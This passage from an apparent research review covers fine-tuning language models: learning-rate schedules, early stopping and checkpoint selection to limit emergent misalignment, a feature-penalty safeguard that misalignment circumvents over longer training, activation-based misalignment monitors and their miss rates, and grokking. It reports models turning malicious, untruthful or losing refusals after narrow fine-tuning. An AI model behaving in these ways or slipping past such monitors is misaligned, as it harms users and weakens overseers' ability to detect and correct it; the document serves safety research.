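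Under the square-root rule used earlier, gaps due only to chance would shrink by a factor of about 3.7 when the number of questions rises from 24 to 320. The observed gaps shrank by factors of 9.7 and 7.3, so there is no sign of a lasting advantage for any schedule. The link between training loss and alignment, however, grew stronger. The models that had learned the risky advice best were usually the most misaligned, regardless of schedule.

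Training loss accounts for about 71% of the variation in alignment scores on the harmful prompts (a correlation of 0.84), but only 26% on 200 everyday questions (a correlation of 0.51). The unexplained variation on everyday questions could be noise, but it leaves more room for other influences, possibly including the schedule.

### How much the null result shows

The test makes a large benefit unlikely for this model and dataset. On the largest question sets, even the most favourable pair of schedules differed by only 1.5 to 4.1 points out of 100. By comparison, the KL penalty that Soligo and colleagues used on a different model and dataset eliminated misaligned answers to their general questions.

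The 29 runs were less varied than one might expect from their number. Zhang and colleagues report that cyclic schedules with the same learning rate produced very similar loss curves. The cosine runs differed early on but eventually converged. This is expected, because cosine runs with the same peak have the same summed learning rate if the rate falls to zero, regardless of warmup or number of restarts. The experiment therefore mainly tested when the weights moved, and to a lesser extent how far.

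The runs may also have stayed in the minimum they would have reached without restarts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and that the runs may instead have reached different minima that all cause emergent misalignment. A developer could investigate by averaging the weight changes of two finished models and measuring the loss of the result, as Gotmare and colleagues did for their image network. A loss well above that of both models would show a barrier between them. With LoRA, the developer would need to average the product $BA$, because averaging $A$ and $B$ separately gives a different model.

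Stronger restarts might reach a different minimum, but they would probably make the model worse. In *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned image networks, pre-trained on a large dataset, on smaller datasets with repeated learning rate cycles. When the peak rate was low, the models from different cycles were nearly identical. A moderate rate gave useful variety. When the rate was high enough to move the networks out of the region around the original, accuracy fell with each cycle because they lost the benefit of pre-training. A language model moved that far from its starting point could lose its refusals along with its other abilities.

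A more basic reason to doubt that restarts could produce narrow models is that a schedule changes the path through weight space but not the loss. When Soligo and colleagues removed the KL penalty from a narrow model, ordinary training returned it to the broad solution. If the loss itself leads away from the narrow solution, there is no narrow minimum for a restart to reach. Their result was for a model trained on bad medical advice, and other data could behave differently.

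The test could have missed a small benefit. $D$ counts a pair only if the better-behaved model also has the lower loss, so it would miss a schedule that improved alignment by ten points while raising the loss very slightly. A more sensitive analysis would fit a curve of alignment against loss for all the runs, then check whether runs from one schedule consistently lie above it. The experiment is also worth repeating with full fine-tuning, which can change the weights in more directions than LoRA.

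For now, a developer has little reason to use restarts to improve safety. A short warmup followed by linear or cosine decay is a sensible default, and effort is better spent on the peak rate and the length of the run. Anyone who tries restarts should compare models saved at the end of a cycle, because Loshchilov and Hutter found that raising the rate often makes a model temporarily worse. It is also safer to start each cycle from the same fine-tuned model than from the end of the previous cycle. Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues found that starting from the same model kept the networks from drifting further away each time and gave better results.

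### Whether warmup protects safety

Starting with a low learning rate might help a model keep its safety training. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracks a direction in a model's internal activity associated with refusing, and reports that this direction shifts most sharply early in fine-tuning. Smaller early steps might reduce that shift, or they might only delay it until the learning rate rises.

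Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *A Better Start*, argue that warmup keeps the first steps inside the "safety basin", a region of low loss. They plotted RoBERTa's path across its loss landscape with and without warmup. Without it, large early steps could carry the weights out of the basin. They then designed a warmup that raises the learning rate faster when the loss responds smoothly and more slowly when it does not. This improved RoBERTa's results by an average of 3.43%.

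That is evidence about task performance, not refusals. RoBERTa is a language model usually fine-tuned to classify text, and it has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Chen, Wen and colleagues define the safety basin as a region where a model's behaviour is both aligned and stable, but their plot shows only the loss. A chat model could keep a low loss on its new task and still become less safe.

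Gotmare and colleagues found that warmup in their image networks mainly limited how much the deeper layers changed, and that freezing those layers had a similar effect. Guo and colleagues traced the loss of refusals in Llama-3.1-8B to its last layers. Warmup might protect refusals if it also limits changes to the last layers of a chat model, but the two results come from very different networks.

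The 29 schedules are the closest thing to a direct test of warmup, and warmups of 5, 30 and 80 steps did not produce a clearly better combination of loss and alignment. But Zhang and colleagues trained on harmful data, where safety loss comes partly from the content of the examples. Warmup could still matter for harmless data, where the loss of safety is a side effect. A developer could test this by fine-tuning a chat model on Dolly with several warmup lengths, keeping the sum of the learning rates constant, and comparing refusals at equal task skill.

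### The schedule used in pretraining

The learning rate schedule used in pre-training can also affect later fine-tuning. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, using either a constant rate after warmup or a linear, cosine or warmup-stable-decay schedule. They then fine-tuned every model on the same instruction data, choosing the best fine-tuning rate for each.

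Before fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model with the constant rate scored 0.8 points below the best of the others on standard tests. After fine-tuning, it scored 1.1 points above the best of them on different tests, which covered instruction following, general knowledge and truthfulness. The smaller model with the constant rate went from 1.7 points behind to 0.3 points ahead.

The gap was larger when Yano and colleagues added a middle stage of training on higher-quality text. The 8-billion-parameter model with a constant learning rate in both stages finished 5.2 points ahead of one with cosine decay in the first stage and further decay in the second, and 1.1 points ahead of the best alternative.

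A constant rate also adds up to a larger total over training than a decaying one, so these models may have moved further during pretraining. The warmup-stable-decay runs help separate the two explanations, because they held the peak rate for most of training and decayed only near the end. After fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model whose rate decayed to zero this way still scored 1.4 points below the constant-rate model. This suggests that the final decay itself makes a model somewhat harder to adapt. Yano and colleagues link this to sharpness, which was two to three times higher in models whose rate had decayed.

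Yano and colleagues did not test refusals or emergent misalignment, and it is hard to guess how the pretraining schedule would affect them. A model that adapts easily might learn well from safety training and lose less of it when its weights change, but it might also learn harmful behaviour more readily from bad data. Most developers cannot choose the pretraining schedule, but Yano and colleagues recommend that companies release models trained without decay. Before following that advice, a company could give models pretrained with and without decay the same safety training and compare how many harmful examples it takes to undo it.

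## Deciding when to stop training

The developer must also decide how long to train and which checkpoint to keep. Early stopping means keeping a checkpoint from before the end of the planned run, traditionally from when the loss on held-out examples stops falling, so that the model doesn't memorize its training data. This rule offers little protection against emergent misalignment, because the held-out examples come from the same narrow domain and contain the same kind of harmful answers. A model can keep getting better at predicting them while becoming more harmful outside that domain.

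Early stopping can prevent emergent misalignment without sacrificing task performance only if the model learns the task before it becomes broadly misaligned. Most of the affected runs on insecure code followed that order, but with bad medical advice, misalignment usually appeared almost at once.

### Insecure code: skill first, misalignment later

Schreiber and Goldstein used open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. At checkpoints throughout roughly 40 training steps, they measured each model's skill at writing insecure code and compared its alignment with that of its secure-code control. To measure alignment, they had each model complete 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", three times each. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored every completion from 0 to 10.

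The clearest case is DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters. In one run, after 8 steps and only 1,024 of the 5,400 examples, it had 93.3% of its final task skill, and its alignment score was still close to the control's. The alignment score then fell sharply and ended 3.06 points below the control's.

The table shows the seven runs that ended with significant misalignment. The "last safe step" is the latest checkpoint at which the model did not differ significantly from its control.

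| Model | Seed | Last safe step | Share of final task skill | Gap from control at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 8 | 93.3% | 3.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 8 | 100% | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 36 | 98.5% | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 24 | 96.6% | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 12 | 75.1% | 1.21 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 32 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 28 | 87.2% | 2.06 |

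On average, these models had 93% of their final skill at the last safe step, and five of the seven had at least 90%. But the last safe step varied even between two runs of the same model. At step 24, Qwen3-235B was still safe with one seed but already misaligned with the other. A developer therefore can't rely on a stopping step from one run in later runs.

Schreiber and Goldstein cite similar evidence from Arnold and Lörch (2025), who divided the change in a model's behaviour into phases. Changes in style and persona peaked first. The deterioration in alignment came last and accounted for only about 3% of the total change.

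### What "safe" means in these results

A checkpoint counted as safe if a significance test comparing it with the control gave a p-value of at least 0.05. This means the test did not detect a difference, which is weaker than showing that there was none. With its other seed, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base finished 1.34 points below its control (p = 0.205), and by this standard the run never became misaligned. The p-value implies a standard error of about 1.06 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from −0.7 to 3.4 points. The model might have been as well aligned as its control or as badly misaligned as DeepSeek-V3.1. Qwen3-30B-Base counted as misaligned with a smaller measured gap because its scores were less noisy.

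Schreiber and Goldstein's search for safe checkpoints adds to the problem. They worked backwards from the end of the run until they reached a checkpoint with no significant difference. Suppose the last four checkpoints are all mildly misaligned, and each test has a 60% chance of detecting it. If the tests are independent, there is an 87% chance ($1-0.6^4$) that at least one misses the misalignment, and the search would then label a misaligned checkpoint safe. This is a greater concern for the runs whose last safe step was 32 or 36 than for DeepSeek-V3.1, whose alignment fell steeply after step 8.

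The sample is also small. The 93% average comes from seven runs of five models, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly misaligned with both seeds. The researchers detected no misalignment at the end of training in the other 16 runs, so those runs can't help determine when to stop.

A checkpoint can also pass the alignment test but fail a truthfulness test. Thirteen runs ended with significantly lower TruthfulQA scores than their controls. In 11 of them, an earlier checkpoint showed no significant loss of truthfulness and had, on average, 99% of the final task skill. In the other two, truthfulness fell before the model had learned much of the task. One was the DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run in the table. Its last safe step for truthfulness was step 3, when it had only 5.9% of its final skill. Its last safe step for alignment was step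 36, so a developer who tested only alignment could have chosen a model that was already less truthful. Of the 15 runs with an alignment or truthfulness problem, only five had both.

### Medical advice: misalignment from the first steps

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with reckless medical advice, and all 12 models ended up significantly misaligned. For 11 of them, the last safe step was between 1 and 4. By then the training loss had fallen 38.6% of the way to its final value on average, and 72.4% at most. The twelfth, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, had no safe checkpoint. Early stopping therefore could not prevent misalignment in any of these models while keeping 90% of what they learned.

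The 38.6% figure measures progress in training loss, while the figures for code measure task skill, so these models may have learned more or less of the task than it suggests. The alignment test also includes prompts about human safety and welfare, which are close to the subject of the training data, so some of the measured misalignment may be the trained behaviour itself rather than a sign that it had spread.

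Truthfulness usually lasted longer. Seven of the 12 medical models became less truthful, and four of those had a safe checkpoint after at least 90% of the loss reduction. Schreiber and Goldstein report this as four out of six because they exclude the model with no safe checkpoint.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, an ICLR workshop paper, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and mathematical data with different amounts of misaligned content and tested a checkpoint every two steps. On the misaligned medical data, the model began to make up facts by step 2. Malicious answers first appeared at steps 14 to 16, 3 to 4% of the way through training. Scores for both behaviours stayed near zero in the runs on clean data.

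Park and colleagues suggest that hallucination appears before malice because it only requires the model to relax a restraint, while malice requires it to reverse its safety training. They report a delay of 18 to 22 checkpoints, or 36 to 44 steps, which is inconsistent with malice appearing by step 16. Their onset times imply a delay of only about 12 to 14 steps. They did not test whether stopping in that interval would produce a useful model, and stopping that early probably leaves little time to learn the task.

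Training on financial advice also seems to cause misalignment early. Rao and colleagues saw misalignment spike soon after training on risky advice began, but the spike did not coincide with the sharp turn in the LoRA weights that Turner and colleagues (2025) had linked to an abrupt transition. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* also found that misalignment generally increased as training loss fell, with no sign of a long delay between learning the task and becoming misaligned.

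If misalignment appears early in training, saving one checkpoint per epoch is not frequent enough. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on a misaligned model's answers to harmless prompts. The misalignment rate was 31.9% after one epoch, 33.0% after two and 33.5% after three. Keeping the first epoch's checkpoint instead of the last would have lowered the rate by only 1.6 percentage points.

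The same problem arises when harmless data erode refusals. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned one aligned model on harmless examples and measured an attack success rate of 66.96% after 100 examples and 67.88% after 5,000. Nearly all of the damage came before the model could have learned much from the larger dataset. Stopping early is more useful with LoRA, since their LoRA model still refused almost all harmful requests after 100 examples and lost much of its safety only with more data.

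### Why the order might depend on the data

A single gradual change could produce both patterns. Suppose that a general tendency towards harmful answers, $h$, grows throughout training, and that some prompts bring it out more easily than others. Let the chance of a harmful answer be

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2(h-b)}}$$

where $b$ is the value of $h$ at which half of the answers to a type of prompt are harmful. Suppose $b$ is 2 for coding tasks and 5 for ordinary questions. When $h$ reaches 3.5, 95% of the model's code is insecure but only 5% of its ordinary answers are harmful. When $h$ reaches 5, the code has hardly changed, but half of the ordinary answers are harmful. The model seems to learn the task first and become misaligned later, although only one thing has changed inside it.

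Reckless medical advice is closer to the test questions about safety and harm, so $b$ for those questions might be 2.5 instead of 5. In that case, by the time the model gives bad medical advice 90% of the time, 77% of its answers to those questions would also be harmful, so there would be no good point at which to stop training.

These numbers are invented, but the idea can be tested. If one tendency drives both behaviours, a model stopped early should already have some of it, and a suggestive prompt should bring it out. If the model instead learns a narrow solution first and moves to a broad one only later, stopping it early should leave it responding to such a prompt much like the control.

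Schreiber and Goldstein ran an experiment of this kind and got different results for the two models they tested. They added system prompts that encouraged bad behaviour and counted completions that scored 3 or lower out of 10 as misaligned. In Qwen3-235B, early stopping had mostly hidden the misalignment. With three of these prompts, the early-stopped model gave misaligned answers 43 to 48% of the time, compared with 52 to 53% for the fully trained model and 21 to 27% for the control trained on secure code.

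In DeepSeek-V3.1, stopping at step 8 seems to have prevented most of the misalignment. Under an "evil" system prompt, 45% of the early-stopped model's answers were misaligned, compared with 74% for the fully trained model and 36% for the control. The total number of completions implies 240 for each combination of model and prompt, so the nine-point difference from the control is about two standard errors, and some misalignment may have remained. But with system prompts about code, 36 to 45% of the early-stopped model's answers were misaligned, compared with 60 to 64% of the control's.

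### Extra epochs can undo a safeguard

Longer training can also defeat a safeguard that worked in a short run. *BLOCK-EM* describes penalizing a model for strengthening the internal features behind emergent misalignment. To find these features, the researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a copy they had misaligned using bad financial advice. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. They then adjusted the features that had changed most, one at a time, and kept 20 that could cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned copy.

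During a new fine-tuning run, they minimized

$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k\in K^+}\max(0,\,z_k-z_k^0)^2+\sum_{k\in K^-}\max(0,\,z_k^0-z_k)^2\right]$$

Here $z_k$ is the activity of feature $k$ in the model during training, and $z_k^0$ is its activity in a frozen copy of the original model. Features in $K^+$ become more active as a model becomes misaligned, and those in $K^-$ become less active. The penalty is zero unless a feature moves in the harmful direction, so it does not restrict other changes to the model.

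The penalty worked well for one epoch. Training on bad financial advice produced a misalignment rate of 40% without the penalty, 21% with $\lambda = 1{,}000$, and 2.8% with $\lambda = 100{,}000$, although 12% of answers were incoherent at the highest setting. With the same 20 features and $\lambda = 13{,}000$, the penalty reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six domains of harmful data. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the trained task fell by about 4%.

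When the researchers trained for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty at layer 20. It still returned when they froze all the later layers, so it did not depend on those layers learning to bypass the penalty. When they replaced the misaligned model's activity at layer 20 with the original model's as it wrote each token, the misalignment disappeared. The harmful signal was therefore already present at that layer.

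The most likely explanation is that the model had learned to produce the same behaviour through features outside the original 20. A new search at layer 20 found more features that could control misalignment. Penalizing both sets together kept misalignment lower over several epochs.

A developer who tests such a safeguard after one epoch should therefore test it again before training longer. The longer runs also used a constant learning rate, so the weights could move as far in each later epoch as in the first. A decaying rate might have slowed the return of misalignment, but the main experiments do not show this.

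### When only the final model is available

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without giving them access to intermediate checkpoints. Schreiber and Goldstein faced this problem with GPT-4o. They first tried splitting the data into parts and fine-tuning on them in sequence, testing the model after each one. Small parts produced no measurable change, and large ones skipped over the point where misalignment began.

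They then fine-tuned GPT-4o at 0.03 times the default learning rate. The gap in alignment between the insecure-code model and its control shrank by 76.5%, from 2.38 points to 0.56, while the model kept 97.7% of its task skill. If OpenAI's optimizer behaves like AdamW, the weights could move only about 3% as far as they could at the default rate. The default was apparently far higher than this task required.

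This result is promising, but it comes from a single learning rate on one model, and nearly a quarter of the gap remained. The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. In their main comparison of GPT-4o models, Schreiber and Goldstein report a gap of 13.4 points out of 100 on the same benchmark, or 1.34 on the ten-point scale. The baselines may differ because the two comparisons used different runs or excluded different answers. With a baseline of 1.34, a remaining gap of 0.56 would mean a reduction of 58%.

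Schreiber and Goldstein estimate that trying several learning rates would remove 85 to 95% of the misalignment, and that access to checkpoints would remove 95 to 100%. They extrapolated these figures from the open models and did not measure them on GPT-4o. A developer who tunes the learning rate should try several low rates and choose the lowest one that teaches the task well enough. Each rate requires a full training run, so this search takes more compute than testing several checkpoints from one run.

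### Cheaper signals for when to test

Running hundreds of questions through every checkpoint is expensive, so a cheap signal that shows when to run the full tests would be useful. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, developed one based on a model's internal activity. They chose seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For each trait, they compared the original model's activity under system prompts that encouraged it and prompts that opposed it, which gave them a direction $d_j$. At every checkpoint they ran 115 neutral prompts and calculated

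$$\Delta s_j = (\bar h_{\text{now}}-\bar h_{\text{start}})\cdot d_j$$

where $\bar h$ is the model's average activity on those prompts. A small statistical model, which they calibrated on earlier fine-tuning runs, turned the seven numbers into a predicted misalignment rate.

The monitor was tested on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using LoRA and three datasets left out of the calibration. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if its misalignment rate was above 6%. The table compares the monitor with two simpler signals.

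| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Total change in internal activity | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

Monitoring training loss would have missed nearly half of the dangerous checkpoints, so a smooth loss curve is weak evidence that a checkpoint is safe. The seven-trait monitor was much more accurate but rarely gave advance warning. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the misalignment rate crossed 6% in four, at the checkpoint where the rate crossed 6% in 16, and later in four. A developer would usually have to go back to an earlier checkpoint after an alarm.

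The monitor also needs recalibration when the setup changes. When Nghiem and colleagues used it on full fine-tuning without recalibrating, it missed more than a fifth of dangerous checkpoints. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the same type of statistical model missed every dangerous checkpoint before recalibration and 16.4% afterwards. The monitor also failed on models that were misaligned before training began. Calibration requires several runs with known misalignment rates, so the monitor makes most sense for a company that fine-tunes the same model many times.

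Hallucination is easier to measure, and Park and colleagues propose it as an early warning. On mathematical data, however, their model's hallucination score rose above 60 out of 100 while its malice score stayed below 1. A developer who stopped training whenever hallucination increased would sometimes stop when malice had not. Hallucination is still a problem in itself, so an increase is at least a good reason to run the full tests.

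### A procedure for choosing a checkpoint

A safer standard than "no significant difference" is to require evidence that any difference is small. Let $\hat\Delta$ be the misalignment rate of the fine-tuned model minus that of its control, and let $\delta$ be the largest difference the developer will accept. A checkpoint passes if

$$\hat\Delta + 1.64\,\mathrm{SE}(\hat\Delta) < \delta$$

The left side is the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives six misaligned answers out of 600 and the control gives three. The difference is 0.5 percentage points and its standard error is about 0.5, so the upper limit is about 1.3. The checkpoint would pass if the developer had set $\delta$ at 2 points, but not at 1. A small or noisy test makes a checkpoint harder to approve under this rule, but easier under the p-value rule.

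The formula assumes that the answers are independent, so the test should use many different questions. The formula is also unreliable when misaligned answers are very rare. Even if a model gives no misaligned answers to 300 independent questions, its true rate of misaligned answers could plausibly be as high as 1%.

A developer could then choose a checkpoint as follows:

1. Before training, set the minimum task skill and the value of $\delta$. Divide the alignment questions into one set for choosing a checkpoint and another for confirming the choice.
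2. Train a control on matched harmless data with the same settings, and save checkpoints of both models at the same steps. In a 40-step run, save every step up to step 10 and every two or three steps after that. In a longer run, save about ten checkpoints in the first tenth of training and another ten or twenty in the rest.
3. Measure task skill on held-out examples and find the first checkpoint that reaches the minimum. Run the alignment tests on that one first. Misalignment usually grows during training, so if this checkpoint fails, later ones will probably fail too.
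4. Test truthfulness and refusals as well, since a model can lose either one while its alignment score stays high. Consider a later checkpoint only if its extra skill is worth having, and run all the tests again.
5. Confirm the choice with the second set of questions. Include system prompts that encourage bad behaviour and prompts that resemble the training data, and give the control the same prompts.
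6. If the checkpoint fails, choose an earlier one that still meets the minimum skill and confirm it with fresh questions. If there is none, change the data, lower the learning rate or add a KL penalty.

The questions should include the same kind of request as the training data, but on other subjects. Askin and colleagues trained models on bad advice, tutoring, critiques or summaries in medicine, finance or sport. Misalignment spread more strongly to the same kind of request in another field than to a different kind of request in the same field. A developer who trains on medical advice should therefore test the model's advice about careers and relationships, not only its summaries of medical articles. Open-ended questions are also more revealing, because some prompts leave little room for an answer that is both coherent and harmful.

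A checkpoint from the middle of a run has also not had the small updates that come at the end of a decaying learning-rate schedule. The developer can instead start a new run whose learning rate decays to zero by the chosen step, which may give a more settled model. This changes the path of training, so the developer needs to test the new model separately. A run with a different seed also needs a new search for a safe stopping point.

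The procedure is hardest to apply when a dataset contains harmful examples that nobody has noticed, because the developer doesn't know which answers to replace in the control. The best available substitute is to compare each checkpoint with the original model, although fine-tuning itself, rather than the harmful examples, may cause part of any difference.

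## Training long after the loss has converged: the evidence from grokking

Some small networks have memorized their training data, seemed to have finished learning, and found the general rule only after many thousands of further steps. Researchers call this grokking. Early stopping, which makes sense if further training brings little benefit and some risk, would have kept these networks from finding the rule. If grokking also happened in fine-tuning, very long runs might make safety training generalize further, or spread a harmful behaviour. But grokking usually takes thousands of passes over the data and is most reliable with strong weight decay, and ordinary fine-tuning has neither.

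### The original result

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to fill in tables of arithmetic. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, where $x/y$ is the number from 0 to 96 that gives a remainder of $x$ when you multiply it by $y$ and divide by 97. They gave the network each number as an unrelated symbol, so it could not use the digits. They trained it on half of the 9,312 possible questions and tested it on the rest.

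Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but test accuracy barely improved until step 100,000 and approached perfection only near step 1,000,000. Test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before falling, so ordinary early stopping would have kept a checkpoint that had learned almost nothing that generalized.

The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. In a task about combining permutations of five objects, when the networks trained on 25 to 30% of the table, each percentage point of data the researchers removed raised the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%. At that rate, removing five points would make the median time five to eight times longer. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rose more nearly together. On one complicated formula, however, the networks had still only memorized their data when training ended, even with 95% of the table.

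Of the settings Power and colleagues tried, weight decay helped most, more than halving the data needed to generalize compared with most of the alternatives. However, the million-step run used no weight decay, so weight decay cannot fully explain grokking.

### The general solution forms before test accuracy jumps

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one of these networks had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and a weight decay of 1.

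The trained network places each number on a circle and adds by rotating. Its logit for an answer $c$, meaning the raw score before the network converts scores into probabilities, is approximately

$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_{k} r_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers to add, $r_k$ are constants, and the sum covers five frequencies $k$. At the right answer every cosine equals 1, and at wrong answers the waves partly cancel. This formula explains 95% of the variation in the logits.

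Once the researchers knew the five frequencies, they could look for the general solution at earlier checkpoints. They measured the loss using only those frequencies to see how well the general circuit (the part of the network that computes the general solution) worked alone. They also measured the training loss without those frequencies to see how much the network still relied on memorized answers.

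For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorized the training data. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the general circuit gradually formed and the network relied on it more and more, although the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The test loss fell suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed the memorized answers.

The researchers took the frequencies from the finished network, so they could not have used these measurements to predict when the jump would come. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated this kind of measurement most completely. Far larger networks that solve many tasks at once are much harder to analyse.

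### Why weight decay can favour the general solution

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, describe grokking as a competition between circuits that memorize and circuits that generalize. The network minimizes

$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}P^2$$

where $L_{\text{answers}}$ is the usual loss, $P$ is the norm of the weights and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay. Their explanation has four steps:

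1. The network learns the memorizing circuit first because it is faster to learn. Training accuracy reaches 100%.
2. The loss can still fall, because larger logits make the correct answers more probable. Larger logits require larger weights, which weight decay penalizes.
3. The general circuit produces the same logits with smaller weights. Varma and colleagues call this greater efficiency.
4. Strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorizing one therefore lowers the total loss. When the general circuit dominates, test accuracy rises.

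In a simple simulation, the test loss never fell if the general circuit was less efficient than the memorising one, and it fell without delay if the network learned both circuits equally fast.

Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data, because a memorizing circuit has to store every new example, while a general one already handles it. The table gives an invented example with 113 possible answers and $\lambda = 0.001$. Both circuits give the correct answer a logit 8 higher than every other, which makes $L_{\text{answers}}$ about 0.037. The general circuit always needs $P^2 = 100$, and the memorizing circuit needs $P^2 = D/10$ for $D$ training examples.

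| Training examples | Total loss, general circuit | Total loss, memorizing circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.087 | 0.062 |
| 1,000 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| 2,000 | 0.087 | 0.137 |

The critical dataset size in this example is 1,000. Below that size, memorizing has a smaller penalty than generalizing, so grokking should not happen, however long training lasts. Doubling $\lambda$ would double both penalties, so the critical size would stay the same.

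This led Varma and colleagues to predict that grokking could run backwards. They took networks that had generalized perfectly and continued training them on a small subset of the same data. When the subset was below a certain size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, even though the networks had seen no new or contradictory examples. As predicted, the final accuracy did not depend on the strength of weight decay. They also trained 200 networks on datasets slightly above the estimated critical size, and at least six settled at partial generalization, including one whose test accuracy stopped at 83%.

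Because the predicted behaviours were so odd, confirming them is strong evidence that efficiency matters in these networks. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete, because grokking can occur without weight decay. They suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar but weaker preference for efficient circuits. They also note that a sharp jump requires a gap between inefficient circuits that are learned quickly and efficient ones that are learned slowly. A language model has many circuits that are learned at different speeds, so it may improve gradually instead.

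### Other explanations of the delay

*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) attributes the delay between memorization and generalization to the size of the weights at the start of training. A network with large weights can easily fit its training data, but networks generalize well only when their weight norm is in a middle range. A network that starts far above that range memorizes the data at once and generalizes later, when weight decay has shrunk its weights. The researchers used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic.

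Later measurements partly support this. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), networks learning arithmetic modulo 59 grokked at a norm between 54.8 and 56.4, whether they trained on 30% or 65% of the data. But this norm rose from 49 to 63 when weight decay fell from 3 to 0.3, so there is no universal threshold. A falling norm isn't necessary either, since the networks in *When Data Falls Short* (2025) grokked without weight decay while their norms grew throughout training.

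*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) proposes that grokking depends on when a network changes its internal features. At first the network fits the data by recombining the features it started with, which is called lazy training. It generalizes only later, when it learns new features that suit the task. This delay requires initial features that suit the task badly, a dataset of moderate size, and a network that starts out lazy.

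Weight decay can set the length of the delay even in a linear model. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, prove that linear regression with weight decay can memorize first and generalize much later. They also show that the choice of training settings can lengthen or remove the delay. Some combinations of weights have no effect on the training answers but do affect the test answers. The gradient never corrects them, so they shrink only through weight decay:

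$$w_t = (1-\alpha\lambda)^t\, w_0$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Shrinking such a combination to 1% of its initial size takes about $4.6/(\alpha\lambda)$ steps, or 4,600 steps with the settings that Nanda and colleagues used ($\alpha = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 1$).

Rounding error can also stop a network from ever grokking. The network turns logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. If the correct answer's logit is about 17 above another, the smaller exponential is too small to change the sum in 32-bit arithmetic. Once this is true of every wrong answer, the correct answer's probability rounds to exactly 1. The loss on that example is then zero, and training on it no longer strengthens the correct answer.

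Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that this happens because a network that gets every training answer right can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its logits. Scaling changes no answers, so it delays useful learning and eventually triggers the rounding problem. When they replaced softmax with a function that grows more slowly, networks grokked without weight decay while their weights became larger. They also removed the part of each gradient that merely scales the weights:

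$$g_\perp = g - \frac{\theta\cdot g}{\theta\cdot\theta}\,\theta$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $\theta$ is the weights. With this change to SGD, a network reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no period of memorization first. Weight decay pulls against the same scaling, which may be why it is such a reliable way to produce grokking.

In each of these explanations, a network quickly finds a poor solution and a slower process then leads it to a better one. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which initialization, regularization, the strength of the pattern and the amount of data jointly determine the delay. The network may also never find the better solution. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026), Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues split an arithmetic dataset in a way that preserved its symmetry, and test performance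 never recovered. "Misalignment" here refers to the geometry of the loss, not to harmful behaviour.

### Why fine-tuning is different

A fine-tuned language model starts with rich features from pretraining. If those features already suit the new task, even lazy training can find a solution that generalizes, and we have no reason to expect a long delay. Kumar and colleagues' conditions are more likely to hold for a task unlike anything in the pretraining text.

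Fine-tuning runs are also far shorter. The million-step run by Power and colleagues made roughly 100,000 passes over its data, whereas developers commonly fine-tune for one to three passes, and 15 is unusually long.

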